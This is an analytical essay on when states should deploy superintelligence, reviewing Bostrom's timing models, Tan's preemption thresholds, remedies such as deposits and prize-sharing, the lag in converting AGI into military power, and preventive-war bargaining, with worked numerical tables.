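In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on how long to wait before deploying superintelligence. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people living in it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether, and when, to have a risky operation. In his models, he considers only the interests of people alive now.

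He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. People who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life should then accept an extinction risk of up to 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. The limit is this high almost entirely because of the assumed medical gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

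Even when the acceptable risk is high, a short wait may be better than launching immediately, because it might make the launch much safer. The average person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile if the reduction in danger from AI outweighs that risk. For example, suppose safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining danger each year. Waiting a year makes sense if the risk is 50 per cent, since it would fall by five percentage points, but not if the risk is 10 per cent, since it would fall by only one. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch in this example is when the remaining risk falls to about 19 per cent.

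The table gives his best delays for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Danger removed each year | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research makes slow but useful progress. A short wait is enough if the research progresses quickly, but if it hardly progresses at all, people die during the wait and safety improves little.

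These results depend heavily on the assumptions. When the starting risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, centuries of extra life count for less and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

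Bostrom's more detailed model separates the wait for AGI from a deliberate pause after it exists. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, and to slow again after they solve the easier problems. In one example, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the danger each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 per cent for the next year and lower after that. The best pause is nine months if the danger starts at 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

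If AGI is instead twenty years away, the best pauses shorten to about four and eleven months, because researchers will have done more of the work by then. But if the decision-maker in the five-year example could also bring AGI forward, and the danger started at 50 per cent, it would do so at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Better medicine before AGI would lengthen the pause. If death rates had already fallen to those of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI arrived, the pause would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. A government that first used ordinary AI to develop effective treatments for ageing could therefore wait longer before deploying AGI. Bostrom thinks this sequence is more plausible if AGI takes several decades, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

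People of different ages would also prefer different dates. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the basic formula gives a wait of 9.4 years for the average person, 12.7 years for someone who can expect to live another 60 years, and 2.5 years for someone who can expect another 15. In October 2026 Xi Jinping is 73 and Donald Trump is 80. If they cared only about their own survival, they would want to move much faster than most of their citizens. But Bostrom observes that older people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

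### The interests of future people

Some readers commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that it leaves out future generations. One argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. Another reader says that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cites a survey in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

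Taking future people into account usually justifies a longer wait, although delay can endanger them too. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to reduce total extinction risk if AI is the larger danger, and to increase it if the other threats are.

How long to wait depends heavily on the decision-maker's standpoint. In one calculation, the danger from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Other threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them. A decision-maker who cares only about whether humanity survives should then wait 29 years, until the danger from AI is below 1 per cent. If the other threats had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, the best wait would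 fall to eight years. With the same danger from AI, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) similarly weighs the danger from AI against other threats. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole. He also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the total danger, because such people may respond by deploying AI they would otherwise have left alone.

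Governments mostly serve people who are already alive, so Bostrom's model probably fits their incentives better than one based only on the survival of humanity. But a government also has to consider what other states will do while it waits.

Bostrom favours pauses in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both sides might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. He also warns that a state might cheat, that exemptions for national security could shift the work into military programmes, and that a temporary pause could become permanent.

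### Deploying before a rival does

The presence of a rival can lead a state to deploy AGI even when it expects deployment to leave it worse off. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) models two equally capable states that are close to deploying AGI. Once one deploys, the other has lost the race.

Safety improves with research time. If τ is the number of years of research and λ is the speed at which researchers learn, the probability that AGI is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ). At λ = 0.139, the probability that AGI is unsafe halves with about every five years of research. Three years of research give a 34 per cent chance of safety, and ten years give 75 per cent.

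Deploying AGI costs the leader I. If the system is safe, it creates a total value of V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are therefore

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state that thinks its rival is about to deploy compares these two payoffs. The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it cancels out. Going first is better if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, which means that V must be above

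I/((1 − 2S)π).

This is the preemption threshold. A state without a rival would instead ask whether the leader's payoff is positive. It would deploy only if V were above the break-even threshold,

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose I is 1, S is 0.1 and π is 0.5. The preemption threshold is 1/(0.8 × 0.5), or 2.5, whatever the size of the disaster. The break-even threshold is 13.3 if D is 10 and 113.3 if D is 100. Between the two thresholds, in a range Tan calls the "suicide region", a state deploys even though it expects a loss.

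If V is 10 and D is 10, for example, the leader expects to lose 1.5 and the follower expects to lose 4.5. If D is 100, they expect to lose 46.5 and 49.5. In both cases a state is better off by 3 if it goes first.

The width of the region, the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, grows from 10.8 when D is 10 to 110.8 when D is 100. (Tan subtracts in the opposite order, which gives a negative number that falls as D rises, although he describes it as increasing.) With a worse disaster, states therefore expect a loss in more of the cases where they already deploy, but they don't deploy at lower values of V.

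More research time before deployment narrows the region, as the next table shows.

| Years of safety research | Chance that AGI is safe | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold if D is 10 | Break-even threshold if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 3.7 | 24.7 | 218 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 13.3 | 113.3 |
| 10 | 75% | 1.7 | 5.2 | 38.3 |

If D is 10, the region is 21 wide after three years of research but only 3.5 wide after ten. A distant arrival date is safer in this respect, as long as the early research applies to the system that arrives. But the preemption threshold also falls, because a state is more eager to win a prize it is more likely to control. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once AGI exists, waiting is most valuable when the states in Tan's model are least willing to do it.

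Each state might also think that its own system is safer than its rival's, though at least one of them must then be wrong. Tan shows that the size of the disaster matters again in this case, but a larger disaster gives a state more reason to go first instead of more reason to wait. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent. It believes that going first reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 if D is 10 and 10 if D is 100. If the follower gets no share of the prize, a benefit of 1 is already enough to offset the entire cost of deployment, so the state would deploy however little AGI was worth.

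For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would persuade states to slow down. If it only convinced them that a larger disaster would be worse than they had thought, the preemption threshold would stay the same. But an accident could convince them that success is less likely. If they cut their estimate of π from 50 to 25 per cent, the threshold would double from 2.5 to 5. An accident that both states regarded as evidence about their own systems could therefore have some effect, even without new regulation.

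### When both states can wait

The disaster cancels out of each state's decision only because each assumes that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If both could wait, waiting would avoid the disaster. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows this, because there a state that doesn't strike first survives, and the threshold for striking is higher the more harmful a war would be.

The table below adds mutual waiting to the illustration with D at 10. Each state gets 0 if neither deploys. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

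| Value of AGI (V) | A state deploys and its rival waits | It waits and its rival deploys | Both rush | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.1 | −4.9 | −5 | Each waits, whatever it expects of the other |
| 10 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −3 | Coordination game |
| 20 | 3 | −4 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 7.5 | −3.5 | 2 | Each deploys, and both gain on average |

When V is 10, which is inside the dangerous range in Tan's model, a state does better by waiting if its rival waits (0 rather than −1.5) and by rushing if its rival rushes (−3 rather than −4.5). That range is therefore a coordination game once the states can wait together. The prisoner's dilemma begins at the break-even threshold of 13.3 and ends at 22, above which deployment benefits the two states combined.

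The size of the disaster now affects how much the states need to trust each other. When V is 10 and D is 10, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to wait too. If D is 100, just over 3 per cent is enough. Tan's headline result suggests the opposite.

In the RAND model, a large enough shared loss makes mutual restraint stable. Tan's model agrees with it that the loss makes no difference when the rival is certain to race. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes states that are already racing. But a race under way can still stop if each side can see that the other has stopped. The models differ in whether a government believes its rival might wait, and inspections or a visible pause could change that belief.

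Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, and argues that this fits his theory. It does, but the acceleration alone doesn't show that either government expected a loss, because governments that didn't believe the warnings, or that thought AGI was valuable enough to justify the risk, could also have sped up.

Setting the payoff from waiting at 0 leaves out both the losses from delay and the gain in safety. Suppose V and D are both 10 and the two states agree to wait five years, which raises the chance of safety from 50 to 75 per cent. Each can then expect a payoff of 0.75 even if both rush after the wait, compared with −1.5 from deploying alone today. Discounting aside, each state therefore prefers to keep the agreement if it would lose less than 2.25 in income and lives from five years without AGI. If its leaders expect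 to lose more, perhaps because they expect AGI to cure most diseases, the agreement fails even if they trust their rival. Large expected benefits can therefore make restraint harder for rivals as well as for a state with no rivals.

Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so they omit the value of keeping the option to deploy later, which he leaves for future research. He also assumes that the two states are equally ready to deploy. He agrees that if monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for several years, a state could return to the break-even rule and take its time. But monitoring could also reveal that the leader was about to finish, which might prompt the state behind to deploy an unsafe system first.

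### Penalties for unsafe deployment

The first of Tan's two proposed remedies is a financial penalty that falls only on the state that deploys. It would deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment and get it back if its AGI proved safe. Since the follower pays nothing, the penalty doesn't cancel out. If the follower gets no share of the prize and π is 0.5, a deposit of 5 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 7. Tan would set the deposit at 2D, which covers the harm to both states. With D at 10, a deposit of 20 raises the threshold to 22, the level at which deployment benefits the two states together.

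This formula doesn't match the proposal it is meant to describe. In the formula, a state loses its deposit only if its AGI proves unsafe, but under the proposal it loses the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so the deposit could be smaller. In the example, 10 would be enough instead of 20.

Tan concedes that no state could deposit even the smaller sum for the worst disasters, since it would be twice the cost of global ruin. He also concedes that a state might gladly forfeit its deposit in return for dominating the world. He thinks penalties would work best for disasters that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and that smaller deposits would still help.

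Enforcement against a great power would be difficult. The deposit would have to be held somewhere the depositing state could not reach, even after it had deployed the most powerful technology in the world. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but Russia continued the war. Russia had also placed those reserves abroad for its own convenience, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing handing over a comparable sum that others could confiscate.

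A government could much more easily demand deposits from its own companies. That would make the companies more careful but also slow them relative to foreign rivals, unless other governments did the same. Certification raises a similar problem, since each government would have to let outsiders examine its most advanced systems and accept their decision if they rejected one.

### Sharing the prize

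Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the benefits, so that it loses less by coming second. He draws on the "windfall clause", O'Keefe and colleagues' 2020 proposal for distributing the profits from advanced AI. The table shows his thresholds applied to the original illustration, with I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10.

| Follower's share (S) | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Width of the region |
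|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 5 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 45% | 20 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The region closes only when the split is nearly equal. The follower's share has to reach (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 5/11 here, or about 45 per cent. If D is 100, it has to reach 49.5 per cent. A moderate increase in the follower's share, from 10 to 30 per cent, prevents deployment when AGI is worth between 2.5 and 5, but it also makes the leader's own deployment less profitable, so the region becomes slightly wider.

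Such a split would be hard to guarantee. A state that expected to dominate the world could promise 45 per cent of the income and then refuse to pay, and the follower would have no way to make it pay. Income is also only part of what is at stake. A follower that received half the profits but depended on the leader for its security might still feel it had lost nearly everything.

The agreement would be more credible if the follower received its share before the winner was known. For example, the two states could build AGI jointly, or each could keep working copies of the other's systems. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader similarly hands over technology step by step instead of promising to compensate the follower at the end. But the more equally the two states share control of AGI, the more they have to trust each other with their most sensitive technology.

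Sharing may also happen without an agreement if the follower can quickly copy the leader's work. At a share of 50 per cent or more, neither state gains by deploying first at any value of V. But easy copying would also spread the system's dangers. The model includes only one deployment, and so only one chance of disaster, while a second state that deployed a careless copy would create another.

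## The lag between the first system and usable power

The first state to build AGI would initially have only a set of files and the computers to run them. It would still have to use these to build a richer economy and better weapons, while its rival kept working on an AGI of its own. How much a state gains by being first depends on how long this takes. Most formal models of the race omit this delay, so the winner receives the prize on the day AGI arrives.

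### From a working system to national power

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND, contains differing views on how quickly AI will bring change. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, assumes that AGI would need more than a few years to spread through large economies and armed forces. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. He adds that people may not hand all of that work over to computers, and his forecast doesn't cover robots.

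A state first needs enough computing power to run many copies of the system. If it has spare chips, it can start at once. Otherwise the wait depends on what it has to build. In 2024 the AI company xAI, by its own account, took 122 days to install 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024, to build its first factory in Arizona and start volume production.

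Firms then have to put the system to use. The US Census Bureau's business survey found just under 4 per cent of American firms using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 per cent in mid-2025. When the survey later asked about use in any part of the business, the figure was roughly twice as high. Electricity spread more slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to factory design. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained little from electricity until they rebuilt them.

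Software spreads faster than motors, but much of what a state wants from AGI is physical. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's latest yearly AI Index, which reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent from AI but finds that robots succeed at only about 12 per cent of real-world tasks.

New weapons add further steps. Fearon, whose contribution to the collection deals with nuclear deterrence, imagines an AGI with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and settle a thousand small questions of design and policy, and the armed forces would then face thousands more decisions before they could use the drones. The people involved want different things and don't share everything they know, and greater intelligence does not remove those conflicts.

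Procurement can take from months to decades. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival and used cheap commercial parts, went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to around two million in 2024, by its government's figures. A country that felt equally threatened by a rival's AGI might also move quickly. Brundage expects competition to make delay intolerable, even for cautious military bureaucracies.

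Armed forces also have to learn how to fight with a new weapon, and the inventor doesn't always learn first. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated Britain and France in a few weeks, although the two allies together had at least as many tanks. The Germans had grouped theirs into fast divisions with radios and trained them to work with aircraft.

How long a state takes to turn AGI into usable power depends on what it uses the AGI for. An AGI that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer networks could be useful within days, because the attack needs no factory. A larger navy would take many years even if AGI designed the ships overnight. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and he thinks a country's success at this depends more on its government and society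 than on the AGI.

### How the pace of improvement magnifies a lead

A lead in months is a poor measure of how much better the leader's systems are. Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate and both states follow the same path. If the lead is L and the doubling time is D, the leader's systems are 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
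|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A state needs a 40-month lead to be ten times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but a lead of just over three months if it doubles every month. This is why people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly care so much about small leads.

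The numbers are illustrative, because no single quantity measures capability. An AI that writes software 64 times as fast does not make an army 64 times as strong. The advantage may also be brief. If progress slows as both states approach the same limit, a rival six months behind will reach it six months after the leader. A 64-fold advantage that lasts six months is of little military use if weapons take three years to build.

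Public measurements show fast but fairly steady progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is a clear improvement, but hardly enough for one country to dominate another.

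### How closely rivals follow

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimates the gap at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

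Epoch AI also reports a four-month gap since January 2026 between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. This gap gives a rough idea of how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, including states with no leading AI company. It does not compare China with the United States, since companies in either country can release or withhold a model's weights.

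The AI Index compares scores instead of dates. It puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, which Caixin Global describes as near parity. This can be consistent with a lag of seven or eight months, because two models can have similar scores on a test that is fairly easy for both, even if the weaker one appeared much later.

Even a gap stated in months depends on how it is measured. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that developers release models in steps, so a follower rarely matches an earlier model exactly. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is nine months counting from the January model and three counting from the July one. The blogger prefers to draw a line between the two American scores, which passes 105 in April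 and gives a gap of six months.

Epoch's figures for open models show the same difficulty. The models were four months behind on average but 8 points behind on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace, probably because the leading companies had just made a large jump. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead over China may also be growing, as American companies use AI to develop their next models. All these comparisons use published models, so they would miss a lead that a company or government kept secret.

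Followers can catch up by copying, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that advancing the frontier becomes steadily more expensive, while a follower can save effort by distilling the leader's models. The German broadcaster DW reports that China has gone from being as much as five years behind to a few months behind, amid accusations that Chinese companies stole intellectual property.

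A state could also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, where a company at level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They place AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months' work could bring them to four or five. Brundage warns that security is improving too slowly for the systems the companies say they will soon build. He notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023.

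A state that stole AGI would still need its own chips and skilled engineers, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states close behind the United States. Theft could therefore give a rival AGI within days of the leader, but not the means to use it on the same scale.

### Whether the leader could dominate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months could complete it before any other project began it. If it takes decades, several projects would probably advance together. In the historical technology races he examined, the gap between first and second was typically a few months to a few years.

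Aschenbrenner also points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army while losing few of its own soldiers, using technology he estimates was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead. If AI compressed a decade of research into each year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead about six years. But the coalition had spent those decades building weapons and training crews as well as doing research. A two-year lead in AI could produce 20 years' worth of designs but fewer aircraft than 20 years of manufacturing would.

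Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Fearon argues that to dominate a nuclear-armed state, the leading state would have to destroy all its weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make invading it extremely dangerous. Even if AGI made a country vastly richer, Fearon doubts that the wealth would let it conquer a state that could destroy some of its cities.

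A disarming strike is hard partly because small chances of missing each weapon add up across an arsenal. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, and each attempt is independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent, still a considerable risk of losing a city. Fearon points out that nobody could test the operation beforehand, so not even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

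Attempts would not be independent if the attacker could disable the whole force through its communications. Fearon thinks this would probably disable the force only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also cut its systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and send orders using codes kept on paper.

A defender would have other countermeasures. It could deploy more decoys and choose routes at random, since an AGI can't predict a coin toss it has no information about. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could hide in large lakes. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that some of these responses would themselves be dangerous.

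Countermeasures also take time. Fearon notes that a defender could protect its conventional missiles more easily if it had time to adapt, and the same is true of nuclear forces. His argument is strongest if the leading state also needs years to build whatever would threaten its rival. It is weaker if one cyberattack could disable both the rival's weapons and its means of repairing them, though he gives good reasons to doubt that this is possible. The argument doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power.

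Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that he dismisses superintelligence too easily, because a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to be certain, but it does little to help governments judge how likely a decisive advantage is, since the same argument could justify fear of almost any capability.

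Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead in AI might not let a state dominate its rivals. In their example, where AI improves through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite the view that military strength depends largely on having many weapons such as drones, which slow progress in robotics would limit. A very fast jump could still open a wide gap, but they think it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

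Their doubts are reasons to think a decisive advantage less likely, but they don't rule it out. The leader would need to be several capability levels ahead, in a way that rivals could not steal or copy, and to use that lead before they found a way to counter it. The gap between American and Chinese models is currently several months, and past experience in factories and armed forces suggests that most of the work of turning AI capability into usable power would take years. The main exception would be a decisive weapon made entirely of software.

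### Ahead but not yet protected

If conversion is slow, the leader will spend years visibly ahead without the defences or weapons that its lead is expected to bring. The United States was in a similar position after 1945. It alone had the atomic bomb, but it had only nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and it kept none of them assembled. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb, built partly from designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on. A month earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought 1953 the most likely date.

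A leader in AI could face something worse, since the Soviet Union had no reason to think that the United States would soon be invulnerable. A rival that expected the leader to gain a perfect defence in three years would have three years to steal the technology, disperse its own weapons or even attack. This would seem more urgent if the leader's system looked more impressive in the laboratory. The leader could try to hide its progress, but the rival might then overestimate the danger.

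### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the main danger is that states have to guess at each other's progress. In her essay, she calls the risky period the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that a powerful technology is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and argues that getting there sooner could shorten the dangerous period.

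Kreps's argument depends on states being able to see enough of each other's progress, for example through published tests and the size of data centres, and on their using AGI mainly to understand crises. She imagines AGI systems that simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, so that rival governments could work from similar forecasts. She recognises that a state that was alone in disclosing its progress might put itself at a disadvantage, and that governments might trust a mistaken forecast.

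Brundage replies, in effect, that speed creates its own dangers. AI companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. The Cold War became more stable only after the superpowers had spent years on diplomacy and ideas such as mutual deterrence. He argues that with AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks.

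Fearon also argues that no AGI could predict whether a particular war will happen, because the outcome depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. An AGI might estimate probabilities, but there are no data from real nuclear wars between great powers to check them against. Two governments could therefore have better simulations and still disagree about which to believe.

Kreps's argument holds only if a faster race doesn't raise the yearly risk of war enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter period of uncertainty. Suppose that uncertainty brings a 3 per cent chance of a major war each year. The total risk is 46 per cent over 20 years and 14 per cent over five, so a faster race looks much safer. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 12 per cent, the total over five years is 47 per cent, about the same as in the 20-year race.

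The uncertainty might also continue after AGI arrives, because nobody would know what the leader could do with it. If that lasted another ten years at the original 3 per cent a year, the total risk in the faster race would rise from 14 to 37 per cent. A faster race brings AGI sooner, but doesn't necessarily shorten the time it takes to build factories and retrain armies. Kreps's case is therefore more convincing if that time is short. Her call for openness doesn't depend on this, since rivals could share test results and report the size of their data centres without racing.

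### What the lag does to the value of arriving first

If both states need the same time to convert AGI into power, the first to start finishes first by the same margin, however long the lag. But the longer the conversion takes, the more a rival can gain by doing it better. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and expecting to put the technology to better use. The table assumes a lead of seven months.

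| The leader needs | The rival gets AGI | Leader's head start if the rival converts equally fast | If the rival needs a quarter less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months after the leader has usable power | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 5 months before | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3 years | 29 months before | 7 months | The rival finishes 2 months earlier |
| 10 years | More than 9 years before | 7 months | The rival finishes 23 months earlier |

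In the top row, the leader has four months to use its new power against a rival without AGI, and in the other rows it has none. China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global, while the United States leads in private investment and in the number of notable models. If the conversion depends mostly on manufacturing, it is quite conceivable that a rival would need a quarter less time.

In the RAND model, a short lag can strengthen the incentive to race. In the earlier example, AGI was worth 100 to the first state and 20 to the second, and racing alone improved a state's prospects by 16. If a very short lag let the winner dominate the loser, coming second might be worth −100 instead of 20. The gain from racing alone would then be 40, and the shared loss would have to exceed 40 for mutual restraint to be stable.

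A long lag has the opposite effect if governments discount the future. Suppose both prizes arrive ten years after AGI, while the danger of losing control arrives with AGI. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the gain of 16 is worth 9.8 when AGI arrives. A shared loss of 10 is then just enough to make mutual restraint stable, though it would not be enough if the prizes came immediately. Delaying AGI itself would shrink the gain and the loss by the same proportion.

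Governments have to decide whether to race or hold back before they know how long the lag will be. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress. A government convinced that the first system will bring immediate dominance has the incentives of the first case, even if its factories and armed forces would need ten years to put the system to use.

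## When a state would attack before its rival arrives

A government that expects AGI to give its rival world dominance could attack while the two sides are still roughly equal, instead of racing or negotiating. This would be a preventive attack, as opposed to a preemptive strike on an enemy that is about to attack. An article in Military Strategy Magazine on North Korea's nuclear programme points out that a preventive attacker can't be sure its rival will ever become dangerous.

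### Why promises don't prevent the attack

Fearon's commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. The rising state could promise to keep the current division, but once stronger it would gain by demanding more, and no court could enforce the promise. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes the declining state's choice as one between a destructive war on good terms today and peace on bad terms later.

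The rising state also wants to avoid this war, since it would be fighting before it was ready. It can offer concessions before power shifts, which have value because the declining state receives them at once. In Powell's analysis, bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that even very generous early concessions can't make up for what the declining state will lose later.

### A condition for attacking

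Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields an income of 1 a year. Each values next year's income at δ times this year's, so holding the prize forever is worth V = 1/(1 − δ). The declining state would win a war today with probability q, and the winner would keep the prize forever. In T years power shifts, and the declining state's chance of winning falls to q − Δ. War costs the declining state c₁ and the rising state c₂.

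If the declining state attacks now, it can expect qV − c₁. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can at most give it the whole income until the shift, which is worth (1 − δ^T)V. After the shift, the rising state won't accept less than it could expect from a war, which leaves the declining state with at most (q − Δ)V + c₂. Attacking is therefore better if

qV − c₁ > (1 − δ^T)V + δ^T[(q − Δ)V + c₂],

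which simplifies to

δ^T × ΔV > (1 − δ^T)(1 − q)V + c₁ + δ^T × c₂.

The left-hand side is the present value of what the declining state would lose from the shift, and the right-hand side is what that state could gain from concessions beforehand, plus the costs of war.

The next table uses illustrative values of δ = 0.95, q = 0.5 and Δ = 0.3, so V is 20. It compares a war that costs each side 2 with one that costs each side 3.

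| Years until the shift | Attack now, if war costs 2 | Best possible peace, if war costs 2 | Attack now, if war costs 3 | Best possible peace, if war costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.7 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 8 | just under 8 | 7 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.6 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 11.6 | 7 | 12.2 |

When war costs each side 2, a state does better by attacking if the shift is up to three years away, though at three years the difference is tiny. At four years, peace is better. When war costs each side 3, peace is better even if the shift is only a year away. If both states earn a good income from AI that a war would interrupt, the lost income is part of the cost of war. The income they expect from AI can therefore outweigh the incentive to attack, even when the shift is near.

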